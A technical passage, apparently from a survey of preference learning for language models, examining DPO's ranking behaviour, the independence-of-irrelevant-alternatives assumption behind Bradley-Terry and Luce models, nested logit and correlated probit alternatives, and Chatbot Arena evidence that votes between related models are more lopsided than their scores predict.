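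Actual training stops well before the ideal. The loss for a pair starts at ln 2, or 0.69, and Chen and colleagues calculate that in the example with β = 0.1, it must fall to 0.41 before the order flips. If w is also 50 tokens longer than l, the reference could easily favor l by a factor of e^50, and the loss would then have to fall below 0.007. When they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs it originally ranked wrongly by the time its validation loss was lowest.

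So the reference policy largely determines the order of probabilities even for responses that annotators compared. It presumably has at least as much influence on responses that nobody compared, whose probabilities training doesn't directly raise or lower.

A model with low ranking accuracy isn't necessarily worse to use. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model was close to the reference model, but further away the win rate fell as ranking accuracy continued to rise. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives wrongly ranked pairs less weight in training and concentrates on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. It beat DPO on two chat benchmarks.

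More recent work does improve the order. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on rankings of five responses. Two versions of their method followed the target ranking more closely than earlier methods for ranked data. A reward model supplied the target rankings, and the researchers kept only those in which neighboring responses had clearly different scores, so the task was easier than matching human judgements of responses that are close in quality.

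They also prove a condition on β that agrees with the formula above. The policy ranks two responses correctly if β is at most the gap between their learned rewards divided by the logarithm of the reference's odds in favor of the worse one. With a gap of ln 4 and odds of a thousand to one, β can be at most 0.2. The proof assumes that the reference gives both responses positive probability.

### Shared parameters

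The defence of DPO is that a language model's parameters are shared across responses, so the responses aren't unrelated options. Song and colleagues, who gave the counterexample, also give an example where this sharing helps. Three responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the policy starts with equal probabilities. The true reward is the first feature plus ten times the second, which gives rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the two weights the other way round, which would make the third response the worst.) Annotators compare only the first two responses. A model that fits the difference of 4.5 between those two can extrapolate to another 4.5 between the second and the third.

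With β = 4.5, the ideal policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both sampled responses, including the one annotators preferred, have lost probability to the unsampled response, which is the best of the three. A drop in the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses therefore does not by itself show that training has failed.

Song and colleagues tested this with 100 artificial responses described by 16 features, and 10,000 comparisons among the first 50. Both DPO and reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response, which was outside those 50, while the average log probability of the preferred responses in the data fell. They then removed the shared features and used 500 responses, half of them in the data. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, although the data contained no information about it. Plain gradient steps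 on separate scores, starting from a uniform policy, should have lowered the unseen half's probability, as they did for C, so this rise probably depends on another detail of the setup.

Shared parameters help only if they link responses in the right way. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single adjustable parameter. When 50 of the 60 comparisons were between the first and third responses, DPO gave the three responses probabilities of 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32. The best response came last, apparently because annotators had rarely compared it with the others. DPO-Positive also reversed the order, while the paper's own method, AuxDPO, ranked the responses correctly. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO put the best response first at 0.48 but still placed the worst (0.31) above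 the middle one (0.21).

This resembles the straight-line reward model that worked for answer S and failed for T. A language model has billions of parameters instead of one or two, so it can represent far more preferences correctly. It can also fit the same comparisons in far more ways, and those fits may differ on unsampled responses.

### New comparisons from the updated policy

A developer can also collect new preference pairs from the policy as it changes. If C has reached a probability of 0.95, about 9.5% of new pairs will compare C with A or B, so a thousand pairs will include about 95 judgements of a response nobody had judged before. If C is bad, it will lose most of these comparisons, and the next round of training will lower its probability.

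Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse DPO with a new batch of labelled pairs in each round. If the first batch is large enough, the updated policy covers the ideal policy's responses better than the old one did, which makes the next batch more informative, and this repeats each round. The number of comparisons needed to reach an error of ε then grows with ln(1/ε). With data collected only from the starting policy, they prove that this number must grow at least as fast as 1/ε² in the worst case. Cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 thus takes about twice as many comparisons with new batches, but can take a hundred times as many without them.

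The theory assumes that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that a linear function of known features can represent the ideal policy. In experiments on practical alignment tasks, training on new batches also outperformed training on fixed data, and its results improved steadily from round to round.

Pan and colleagues found that a small share of fresh responses can be enough to improve a model. They replaced 10% of their data with pairs whose rejected response came from the model being trained. The score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an automated judge, rose from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. Going from 10% to 20% added nothing in either case, and with good chosen responses the score on a test of truthfulness fell by about two points.

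The quality of the chosen responses mattered much more in their experiments than the quality of the rejected ones. Improving the chosen response raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8 to 36.5 when the rejected response was always the worst available. When the chosen response was always the best available, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 regardless of which response was rejected. This fits their argument that DPO can't easily promote good responses that are missing from the data, although a benchmark score is only indirect evidence of that.

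New batches work much better for catching bad responses than for finding good ones. A bad response that gains a lot of probability soon turns up in a menu, where annotators can reject it, but a good response that stays at one in a million will probably be missing from the next batch too. Kim and colleagues' guarantee reflects this, because the size of the first batch depends on how well the starting policy covers the ideal one. They also propose choosing some pairs in advance so that the responses' features vary in every relevant direction. In their model, this removes the dependence on coverage and takes only two rounds, but the developer must know which features matter and be able to produce responses that have them.

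## What happens when responses are compared in groups?

Most preference data consist of pairs, but developers sometimes show annotators larger menus or want to compare classes of responses, such as short answers and long ones. On a larger menu, the annotator picks one response, although some of the others may be near-copies of it. A comparison between classes involves many responses, including ones that nobody sampled. Luce's formula handles both cases by adding up weights, which gives misleading results when people see the members of a class as more or less the same.

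### Picking one response from a larger menu

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) starts with a version of Debreu's buses that uses three one-word guesses at a person's favorite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, and the cat lovers don't care whether they get "cat" or "feline". "Dog" should therefore still get half the choices when "feline" is added, but a Luce model with equal weights gives it a third.

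In the general version, there are two types of people and two classes of responses. Each person likes all the responses in one class equally and none in the other, and picks at random among the liked responses on the menu. Suppose 60% of people like one class (the majority class) and 40% like the other (the minority class). If a menu holds two majority responses and one minority response, the 60% split evenly between the two majority responses, so each gets a share of 0.3 and the minority response gets 0.4.

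A Luce model can match these shares exactly by giving the minority response 4/3 of the weight of each majority response. The minority response's reward is then higher by ln(4/3), or about 0.29, and the model predicts it would win 57% of pairs against either of the others. In real pairs it would win 40%, so the model ranks the two classes in the wrong order even though it fits the menu data perfectly.

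Here the menu always had the same composition. Xu and colleagues also consider menus of m responses that the sampling policy draws independently. Let z be the probability that a draw comes from a given class, and p the share of people who prefer that class. They prove that with three or more responses per menu and unlimited data, a Luce model with one reward per class ranks this class last if p < F(z), where

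F(z) = (z − z^m) / (1 − z^m − (1 − z)^m)

F(z) is the average share of places that the class holds on menus containing both classes. If all responses had equal weights, the class would win that share of those menus. The share it actually wins is p. If p is smaller than F(z), the best fit gives the class a lower weight than its rival.

When a pair contains one response from each class, each class holds half the places, so F(z) is 1/2 whatever the value of z, and the class that most people prefer ranks first. On larger menus, the ranking also depends on how often each class is sampled. The table shows this for a class that 60% of people prefer and that makes up 80% of the policy's samples.

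| Responses per menu | F(0.8) | Fitted chance that a majority response beats a minority one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 43% |
| 10 | 0.78 | 29% |

With three responses the two classes tie, and with four or more the order reverses. (The fixed menu of three reversed the order already, but random menus of three sometimes contain two minority responses, which pushes the other way.)

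As menus get longer, F(z) approaches z. A class then ranks first if its share of the choices is larger than its share of the samples, so the fitted reward measures how popular a class is compared with how often the policy produces it. This favors rarely sampled classes. Suppose a class makes up 1% of samples and annotators see menus of four. F(0.01) is about 0.25, so the class ranks first if just over a quarter of people prefer it. The threshold is this low because when such a response appears, it's usually alone against three responses that split the remaining votes.

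Xu and colleagues simulated this with 10 responses in the majority class and 100 in the minority class, and the same values of 60% and 80%. With pairs, both reward learning and DPO produced policies that consistently gave majority responses once there were enough data, but with larger menus the policies consistently gave minority responses.

The penalty for departing from the reference policy affects how completely the policy switches. In the theorem, the minority class ends up with all the probability because the paper's training objective multiplies the reward by the number of records but not the penalty. The penalty therefore becomes negligible as the data grow. With a penalty of fixed strength β, the change is smaller. In the row for menus of four, a minority response has about 1.35 times the weight of a majority one, so the ideal policy raises the minority class's probability from 20%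 to 25% when β = 1, and to 83% when β = 0.1.

### An experiment with menus of four

Xu and colleagues tested this on a real reward model with a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually answered with a plain no, while GPT-4 added a detail or two about Oppenheimer. They collected 200 responses from each model and kept half for testing. They then built two training sets. One had 800 pairs, each with one response from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4, and the other had 800 menus of four, each with one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

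GPT-4 also acted as the annotator, with instructions to choose as someone who wanted a concise answer in 30% of cases and as someone who wanted to learn more in the other 70%. It chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time on menus of either size, so the two extra GPT-4 responses added almost no votes to the GPT-4 total.

The reward model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of the choices in 1,000 test pairs. That is about as good as possible, since always picking the GPT-4 response would also be right 70% of the time. The reward model trained on menus of four was right less than half the time, because it tended to give GPT-3.5 responses the higher score.

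The numbers agree with the theory. If three GPT-4 responses share 70% of the choices, each gets about 23%, compared with 30% for the GPT-3.5 response. A Luce model fitted to these shares predicts that GPT-3.5 wins 56% of pairs. (The paper explains this with a chooser who picks a concise response over one informative response 2/5 of the time, and states that two more informative responses would raise this to 2/3 under Luce's axiom. They would lower it to 2/11.)

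The reversal depended on what the menus contained. GPT-4 held three quarters of the places, so it needed more than 75% of the choices to rank first. If it had won 80%, the ranking would have been correct, but the fitted odds in its favor would have been 4 to 3 instead of 4 to 1. The researchers report similar results for other prompts. However, the annotators were simulated, and their instructions split them into two groups much like those in the theory. Human annotators might care more about the differences between two informative answers, in which case extra copies would win some votes of their own.

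Developers may have good reasons to collect choices from larger menus. Xu and colleagues mention software that suggests several replies to a customer-service worker, who picks one to send. Each pick is a free preference record, and the suggestions are likely to include near-copies.

As a remedy, they suggest converting each choice from a larger menu into several pairs, which they expect to be more robust but haven't tested. It wouldn't help in their own example with shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If we count the winner as beating each of the other two responses, a given majority response beats the minority one on 30% of menus and loses to it on 40%, so the odds are still 4 to 3 in favor of the minority response.

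Complete rankings would help. Someone who prefers the majority class ranks both of its responses above the minority one, and someone who prefers the minority class does the opposite. If we split these rankings into pairs, each majority response beats the minority one 60% of the time, as it should. A Plackett-Luce model fitted to the same rankings also gets the order right, but it overstates the lead at 67%. Complete rankings also take annotators more work, since they must rank responses they don't care about.

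### When the size of a class matters

A related failure can occur even with pairs. Inclusive learning tries to make a policy reflect the whole range of people's preferences instead of always producing what the majority likes. It uses the policy's probabilities as Luce weights. The loss for each record is −ln of the chosen response's share of the menu's total probability, and training also penalizes departures from the reference policy. If 60% of people prefer one class of responses and 40% prefer the other, the policy should ideally produce the classes in those proportions.

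Suppose every pair contains one response from each class. To fit the choices, the policy must make each majority response 1.5 times as probable as each minority response. With 10 majority responses, the total for that class is proportional to 15, while the total for the minority class is proportional to its number of members. The majority class therefore gets

15 / (15 + size of the minority class)

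This is 60% when the minority class also has 10 members, 13% when it has 100, and 1.5% when it has 1,000. Preferences are the same in all three cases, and the policy still predicts every pair correctly.

Xu and colleagues prove that the majority class's share goes to zero as the minority class grows. They prove the same for sequence likelihood calibration, which trains the policy to make each chosen response more probable than the rejected one by some margin. They expect both methods to favor long responses. An idea that takes a thousand words to express can be worded in far more ways than one that takes ten, so the policy may express the longer idea most of the time even though more people prefer the shorter one.

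DPO avoids this problem on pairs because its rewards depend on how much each response's probability has changed since the start of training. Suppose the reference policy gives the majority class 80% of the probability, as in the simulation. With β = 1, the ideal DPO policy multiplies those 4-to-1 odds by 1.5, so the majority class gets 6/7 of the probability however many responses each class contains. Standard reward learning leads to the same ideal policy. Class size can still matter indirectly, because a reference policy may already give a lot of probability to an idea that can be worded in many ways.

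Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the flaw has little effect on the most common approach, which uses pairs and a separate reward model. The work on clone robustness showed that near-copies can still distort a ranking learned from pairs when preferences form a cycle, but this requires a more complicated disagreement than a split into two camps.

### What larger menus can reveal

Developers have a reason to keep using larger menus, because these can provide evidence that some responses are near-copies. When "dog" wins half the choices from "dog", "cat" and "feline", instead of a third, this is evidence that "cat" and "feline" are near-copies. Luce's model can't represent that similarity, so it raises the weight of "dog" instead. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that can represent it.

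Their model is the correlated probit, a random utility model in which the random deviations from each option's average utility are jointly normal and can be correlated. A positive correlation between two responses means people who like one unusually well tend to like the other too.

The first theorem is that these correlations can't be determined from pairwise comparisons. For any correlated probit with at least three options, infinitely many others with different averages or correlations give the same win rate for every pair. For example, if all the average utilities are equal, every option beats every other 50% of the time, whether the disturbances are independent or almost identical.

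Choices from menus of three remove the ambiguity. Suppose "dog", "cat" and "feline" have the same average utility and equally large disturbances, and that the disturbance for "dog" is independent of the other two. If "cat" and "feline" have a correlation of ρ, "dog" wins the menu of three with probability

1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2) / (2π)

"Dog" wins 1/3 of the time when ρ = 0, 43% when ρ = 0.8, and 1/2 when ρ = 1. So if it wins 43% of the time, we can infer a correlation of 0.8. A Luce model fitted to the same choices would predict that "dog" beats "cat" in 60% of pairs, although they are equally popular.

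Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that, in general, choices from menus of three determine all the averages and correlations, apart from changes that can't affect any choice, such as adding the same amount to every utility. For options i, j and k, they first calculate how often people rank them in exactly that order. This equals how often j beats k in a pair, minus how often j wins from a menu of all three, because the subtraction leaves only the cases where j beats k but loses to i. These ranking probabilities determine the averages and correlations for each group of three, up to a scale. Since different groups share options, the scales can be matched and the groups combined into one model.

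Their estimator carries out this procedure with a limited number of choices and needs only about n² groups of three instead of all n³. The number of observations it needs to estimate every average and correlation to within ε grows roughly as n²/ε². They also prove that no method can do fundamentally better, because every pair of options has to appear together on enough menus.

Under the lower bound, no method can guarantee an error below 0.0125 with 95% confidence, on a scale where the average variance is 1, if a pair of options appears together on fewer than about 300 menus. One hundred responses form 4,950 pairs, and each menu of three covers three of them, so a single prompt would need about half a million choices. The guarantee also assumes that every possible ranking of any three options has a probability of at least γ, and the required number of observations grows as 1/γ^24. If one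 of the options is gibberish, γ is tiny and the guarantee is useless in practice.

An unsampled response appears on no menus at all, so its correlations have to come from its features, just as its reward does.

In synthetic tests, each model was given a simulated user's ranking of four options and had to predict which of two others the user would prefer. When all options had the same average utility but fell into two strongly opposed groups, the probit trained on menus of three was right 79% of the time. Luce's model and the probit trained on pairs were both right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The probit trained on pairs also found correlations in data that had none, and its results sometimes depended on its random starting values.

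The gains were much smaller on real data about sushi, jokes and films. The probit trained on menus of three had an accuracy of 68% on one sushi dataset, compared with 66% for Luce's model. On most of the other datasets, the two models were within a point of each other. The researchers attribute this to differences in average popularity, which dominate these datasets. None of the datasets contained responses from language models, so we don't know how much modelling correlations would help with those.

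Correlations were more useful for deciding which options to offer together. For the best menu of two kinds of sushi, Luce's model selected fatty tuna and tuna, the two safest choices. The probit trained on menus of three replaced fatty tuna with sea urchin, which some people love and others hate. More people in the test group found their favorite on that menu.

Developers may not need the correlations to rank responses. In a correlated probit, the option with the higher average utility wins more than half of its comparisons with the other, so accurate win rates are enough to rank them. Win rates don't determine how far apart the averages are, because a 70% win rate could come from a small difference between very similar options or a large one between very different options. These distances matter if a developer uses them as rewards, since they affect how much probability moves from one response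 to another.

### How strong is a class of responses?

Suppose a menu holds three paraphrases of the same answer, each with weight 1, and a rival answer with weight 2. The rival beats each paraphrase in 2/3 of pairs, but Luce's formula gives it only 2/5 of the choices from the full menu, because the paraphrases together have a weight of 3. Which group of responses ranks as stronger can therefore depend on the rule used to combine the weights within each group.

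The table shows the results of several rules for this example and for a second one, in which a class with weights 8 and 2 is compared with a rival of weight 5.

| Strength of the class | Rival's win rate against 1, 1, 1 | Rival's win rate against 8, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weights | 40% | 33% |
| Average weight | 67% | 50% |
| Weight of a randomly drawn member | 67% | 55% |
| Weight of the best member | 67% | 38% |
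| Product of the weights | 67% | 24% |

If Luce's axiom holds, the sum of a class's members' weights is the right rule when the menu contains all of them, since it gives the probability that the winner comes from that class. When the policy supplies one random member for a pair, we should instead average the members' win rates. Using their average weight gives the same answer only when all members are equally good, and otherwise makes the class look too strong. If a developer generates many responses and keeps only the best one, the class's strength depends on its best member.

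The rules also treat unsampled members differently. The sum rule counts every possible text in the class. If each response has its own free weight, the ghost item described earlier gives every uncompared text a weight of 1. A class of a thousand uncompared texts would then have a strength of 1,000, more than almost any response that annotators liked. The inclusive-learning result has the same cause, since 15/(15 + size of the minority class) is the sum rule applied to ten weights of 1.5 and a minority class whose members each have a weight of 1.

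Unsampled responses have little effect on a group's average over the policy's samples, as long as they remain rare. The best response in a group is hard to identify from preference data because the policy may never have produced it.

### Models for teams

Statisticians have developed versions of Bradley-Terry for games between teams, which estimate the strength of each player from the results. Huang, Weng and Lin (2006), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models and Multi-class Probability Estimates*, use the sum rule, so the probability that team I beats team J is

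(sum of w(i) over every i in I) / (sum of w(k) over every k in I or J)

They apply it to classifiers that sort items into many categories by answering a series of simpler questions, such as whether a handwritten digit is more likely to be a 1 or a 7 than a 3 or an 8. The sum is clearly right here, because a digit can't be both a 1 and a 7, so the probability that it is one of them is the sum of their probabilities. Paraphrases don't exclude each other, because someone who likes one will probably also like the others.

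*Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* (2010) fits the same formula by assigning each team win to one member of the winning team, with probability proportional to the members' weights. If the winning team has two members with weights of 3 and 1, the first is assigned the win with probability 3/4. This makes the link to Luce explicit by treating a team's win as a choice of one individual whose identity was not recorded.

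One extension that Huang and colleagues discuss lets individuals have different weights. If each member of a class has a weight of one divided by the size of the class, the sum becomes the average.

Coyette, Modera and colleagues (2026), in *On rankings in multiplayer games*, multiply the weights instead, which is equivalent to adding the players' rewards. But rewards have no natural zero, so the scale of the weights is arbitrary. Multiplying all the weights by 10 changes no predictions under the sum rule, but under the product rule it would change the three paraphrases' strength from 1 to 1,000 and the rival's from 2 to 20, so the rival's win rate would fall from 67% to 2%. The problem disappears when both teams have the same number of players, because both strengths then change by the same factor.

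Coyette and colleagues compared the sum, the product and a simpler method that counts every player on the winning team as beating every player on the losing team. They simulated games with four players, where 90% of the games were two against two and the rest were one against three. All three methods recovered the players' strengths about equally well, although the simulated games followed the product rule.

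They also fitted the methods to 300 games of whist among 17 players, all authors of the paper. The three sets of strengths and the simple win rates all correlated above 0.9 with each other. No two rankings were identical, but the same player came first in all of them. Players with fewer than twenty games tended to rank near the top or the bottom, as rarely compared responses do.

The agreement is reassuring for teams of similar size whose members change from game to game, but it is weak evidence about how a class with one member compares with a class of thousands. Coyette and colleagues leave the effect of team size for later work. Changing the teams also matters for fitting the model, because if two responses always appear in the same class, the results determine only their combined strength, and any split of that strength between them fits equally well.

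### The nested logit

In the nested logit, the chooser first picks a group of similar options and then one of its members, with a Luce-type rule at each step. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues give the example of choosing among a cat, a golden retriever and a borzoi by first deciding between cats and dogs. Adding the cat doesn't change the odds between the two dogs, but adding the retriever can change the odds between the cat and the borzoi.

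The model gives each group g on the menu a combined strength

W(g) = (sum of w(k)^(1/λ) over every k in g)^λ

and the probability of choosing option i from group g is

P(i) = W(g) / (sum of W(h) over every group h) × w(i)^(1/λ) / (sum of w(k)^(1/λ) over every k in g)

The sums include only options on the menu. The dissimilarity parameter λ lies between 0 and 1 and can differ between groups. It measures how independently people judge the members of a group. In random utility terms, the correlation between the disturbances of two members is 1 − λ². When λ = 1, the disturbances are independent and the formula reduces to Luce's. As λ approaches 0, people judge the members almost identically, apart from any fixed differences in weight.

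The parameter λ also connects two of the rules for class strength. At λ = 1, W(g) is the sum of the weights, and as λ approaches 0, W(g) approaches the weight of the best member.

In the paraphrase example, W is 3^λ and the rival's share of the full menu is 2/(2 + 3^λ). This share is 2/5 when λ = 1 and about 54% when λ = 0.5, and it approaches 2/3 as λ goes to 0. At that limit, the model treats the three paraphrases as a single option, so the rival's share of the full menu equals its share in pairs. In the case with shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, if the two majority responses form one group, the nested logit at the same limit can match these shares while predicting that each majority response beats the minority response 60% of the time.

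Even pairwise comparisons can sometimes be enough to estimate λ in a nested logit, because the model assumes more than the correlated probit does. Suppose A and B are in the same group, A beats an outside response at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats that outside response half the time. Luce's product rule then predicts odds of 2 to 1 for A over B, while the nested logit predicts 2^(1/λ) to 1, which is 4 to 1 when λ = 0.5. The nested logit's odds are higher because people who judge two responses in nearly the same way will agree more often on which is slightly better. But if A and B have equal weights, the odds between them are even for every λ, and only larger menus can help estimate it.

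Someone also has to decide which responses belong together. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues cite a result that the number of statistical tests needed to recover the groups from choices grows at least as fast as the square of the number of responses, so 1,000 responses would need something like a million tests. A developer could instead group responses by their text, for example by putting all refusals into one group. This would also assign unsampled responses to groups, but annotators may not see the groups the same way. A mixture of several Luce models, one for each type of annotator, avoids the need for groups, although Fang and colleagues describe such mixtures as notoriously difficult to analyse.

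If a class has very many possible members, even a small λ may not offset their number. If a million paraphrases each have weight 1 and λ = 0.1, their combined strength is 1,000,000^0.1, or about 4. The rival with weight 2 would then get only a third of the choices from a menu containing all of them, although it beats each paraphrase two times out of three in a pairwise comparison. No annotator will ever see such a menu, and a λ estimated from menus of three or four responses may not apply to one that long.

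## Does the independence assumption hold in measured choices?

Ordinary preference data can't show whether annotators obey Luce's axiom. When each response appears in only one pair, some set of weights fits every win rate perfectly. A reward model that scores text makes stronger predictions, but if they fail, either its features or the axiom could be at fault. A clean test needs the same options to appear in many menus. Researchers have therefore tested the axiom mainly on whole language models, which are compared in thousands of votes, and on choices made by language models.

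### What pairs and larger menus can test

Pairwise comparisons can test only the product rule, under which the odds of A over B and of B over C determine the odds of A over C. If votes between A and C contradict that prediction, no Luce model fits. Even if they match it, the independence axiom may fail on larger menus, as it does for the car and the two buses.

Testing IIA itself requires choices from different menus. Luce considered comparing the odds between two options when they are offered alone with the odds when a third is added, and estimated that this would take thousands of observations. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose A and B are equally popular as a pair, and adding an equally popular C changes the odds between them by 10%. An 80% chance of detecting this change at the 5% significance level requires about 8,600 choices from each menu.

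That calculation covers one change on one menu. In *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, Seshadri and Ugander (2020) derived a lower bound on the number of choices a test needs to catch any violation of a given size. They measure size by δ, the largest difference in any event's probability between the actual choices and the closest Luce model. The bound grows with the square root of d, the sum of the sizes of all the menus under test, and with 1/δ², apart from a correction for how the menus overlap. If the test covers every menu that n options can form, d is about n × 2^(n−1), and the bound roughly doubles with every two options added. If it covers only pairs, the bound grows in proportion to n.

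The proof starts with a chooser who picks at random from every menu. It then raises some probabilities and lowers others, keeping each option's total number of wins the same. The fitted weights depend only on those totals, so they stay equal even though the choices no longer fit Luce's model. The earlier cycle among the short, well-sourced and friendly answers is a small example. Many large menus create many separate loops, each of which can be shifted in either direction, and a general test has to detect every combination of these shifts.

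These bounds give the minimum amount of data a test needs, which may not be enough for any known test. They also assume some data from every menu under test, but no menu that contains an unsampled response appears in the data. When menus are missing, no test beats a random guess in the worst case, because all the violations could be on those menus.

Economists' standard tests of the independence assumption compare estimates from the model fitted with and without one option. Seshadri and Ugander report that in simulations these tests often reject data generated by a Luce model, even in very large samples, and often accept data generated by other models. Looking for one particular violation that theory predicts is easier.

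### Near-copies in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed language models, and vote for the better answer or a tie. Its public leaderboard gives each model one Bradley-Terry score. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used its votes to test the prediction that votes between near-copies are more lopsided than the models' scores imply. If two models share most of their strengths and quirks, voters should compare them on the few remaining differences and agree more often about which is better. The nested logit makes the same prediction for two options in one group.

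The options in this study are models, each represented by many different answers. Bakshi and colleagues added a multiplier k to the Bradley-Terry formula:

ln(odds of i against j) = k × (s(i) − s(j))

Here, s is a model's score. The value of k was set to 1 for unrelated models and estimated for three kinds of related models: versions of one model released at different dates, sizes of one generation, and other models from the same lab. These labels were assigned before any votes were used. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%.

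Their main dataset has 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 50 remaining votes, they had 1.14 million votes on 2,650 pairs of models. The pairs included 17 version pairs, 49 size pairs and 119 same-lab pairs. They repeated the analysis on a 2025 release with newer models and about a thirteenth of the votes. The table gives k, with 95% intervals where the paper reports them.

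| Votes used | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24, ties dropped | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) |
| 2023–24, ties as a separate outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| 2023–24, ties as half a win each | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| 2025, ties dropped | 1.23 (0.97 to 2.37) | 1.21 (1.01 to 1.45) | 1.16 (1.00 to 1.34) |
| Both releases combined | 1.35 (1.12 to 1.62) | 1.25 (1.17 to 1.34) | 1.12 (1.07 to 1.17) |

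One of the size pairs illustrates the multiplier. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against the same other models implied it would win 60.3%.

The newer release shows the same pattern but is too small to settle much by itself. The treatment of ties matters most for versions, because voters called a tie in 44% of votes between versions and 35% of votes between unrelated models. When voters do see a difference between versions, they agree about it more than they do for unrelated models.

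A check that doesn't depend on the fitted scores gives similar results. For each pair of models, Bakshi and colleagues compared the log odds from direct votes with the log odds implied by results against shared opponents. Under the product rule, the direct log odds should rise one for one with the indirect log odds. The slope was 0.99 for unrelated models, but 1.28 for different versions of a model, 1.23 for different sizes of a model and 1.10 for models from the same lab.

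The timing of votes doesn't seem to explain the difference. The Arena shows new models heavily in their first weeks, often against their predecessors, but leaving out each model's first four weeks raised the multiplier for versions to 1.64. Unrelated models released within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99.

### Similar wording

Bakshi and colleagues also replaced the family labels with measures of how similar two models' answers are in wording, style and meaning. For wording, they measured how many words the answers share, giving rare words more weight. For style, they compared length and formatting, such as headings and bullet points. For meaning, they used embeddings from a language model.

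In the 2025 release, k rose by 12% for each standard deviation increase in similarity of wording. Once the model included wording, the family labels added almost nothing. In a 2024 release that includes the text of the answers, style was the best predictor, and the family labels still added information. The study therefore doesn't establish that similar text accounts for the whole effect. Models from one family also share training data, which could make both their answers and their strengths similar.

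In both releases, wording and style predicted the multiplier better than meaning did. The clone-robust method described earlier relies on distances between responses, so if those distances come from an embedding that mostly captures meaning, the method may miss responses that voters treat as near-copies.

### Small changes in rank, larger changes in odds

These violations hardly affect the leaderboard. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for relatedness, the new scores had a rank correlation of 0.9999 with the old ones. No model moved more than three places, and no two related models (different versions, different sizes or models from the same lab) swapped order. About 89% of the votes compare unrelated models, and those votes largely determine the scores.

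The odds between relatives do change. On votes held out from fitting, ordinary Bradley-Terry scores put the log odds between relatives about 9% too close to even. This matters when a lab compares a new version with the old one. In simulations from the fitted model, about 260 direct votes between the two versions were enough to estimate their win rate to within 3 percentage points. When the votes were instead against other opponents and the lab used ordinary Bradley-Terry, an error of about 2.5 points remained however many votes it collected.

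The correction improved predictions of held-out votes mostly by predicting ties better. When the researchers applied a correction learned from the older votes, unchanged, to the 2025 release, the gain in predicted win odds was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Typical score gaps between relatives are about 0.5, where a 10% change in log odds moves the win rate by only about one percentage point. The violation is well supported in the large dataset, but the data don't show that one fixed correction works for new models.

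### Adding a near-copy to the menu

Arena votes can't show whether a near-copy of a model takes votes mainly from that model, because the site shows only two answers at a time. Bakshi and colleagues tested this by using language models as judges and varying the set of answers they chose from. Eight models, including two pairs that differed in version and two that differed in size, answered 200 prompts from the Arena. Four judges from different labs then picked the best of two or three anonymous answers, making 138,400 judgements.

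The test compares the odds of an outsider T against a model S1 in two cases, one where the third answer comes from S1's sibling S2 and one where it comes from an unrelated model U about as strong as S2. Luce's axiom predicts no difference. If S2 takes votes mainly from S1, the odds of T against S1 should be higher when S2 provides the third answer.

When the researchers added up choices over all prompts, the log odds rose by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), or about 10% in the odds. This is about a seventh of the rise in the example of identical buses, where the odds double and the log odds rise by 0.69.

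Pooling choices across prompts can produce such a shift even if the axiom holds on every prompt. Suppose half the prompts ask for code and half for poems. S1 and S2 each have weight 3 on code and 1 on poems, T has 1 on code and 3 on poems, and U has 2 on both. When the menu is S1, T and U, S1 gets 1/2 of the choices on code and 1/6 on poems, and T gets the reverse, so they are chosen equally often overall. When S2 replaces U, S1 gets 3/7 on code and 1/5 on poems, while T gets 1/7 and 3/5. The overall odds of T against S1 rise from 1 to 1.18, although they stay at 1 to 3 on code and 3 to 1 on poems.

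When Bakshi and colleagues compared odds within prompts instead, the average shift was only 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09). Two judges, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, still showed a clear shift of 0.12 each. The estimates for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were slightly negative, with intervals that included zero. Siblings also tended to do well on the same prompts, as in the example. The comparison within prompts is the relevant one for a reward model, and it gives only weak evidence for the bus effect.

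The judges' choices also give reason for caution about estimating the nested logit from pairs. For three of the four judges, the nested logit with dissimilarity parameters fitted to pairs predicted choices from menus of three worse than Luce's model did. With Claude Haiku 5.5 as the judge, adding the other size of the same model to the menu took votes from the outsider instead of the sibling, the opposite of what the nested logit predicts.

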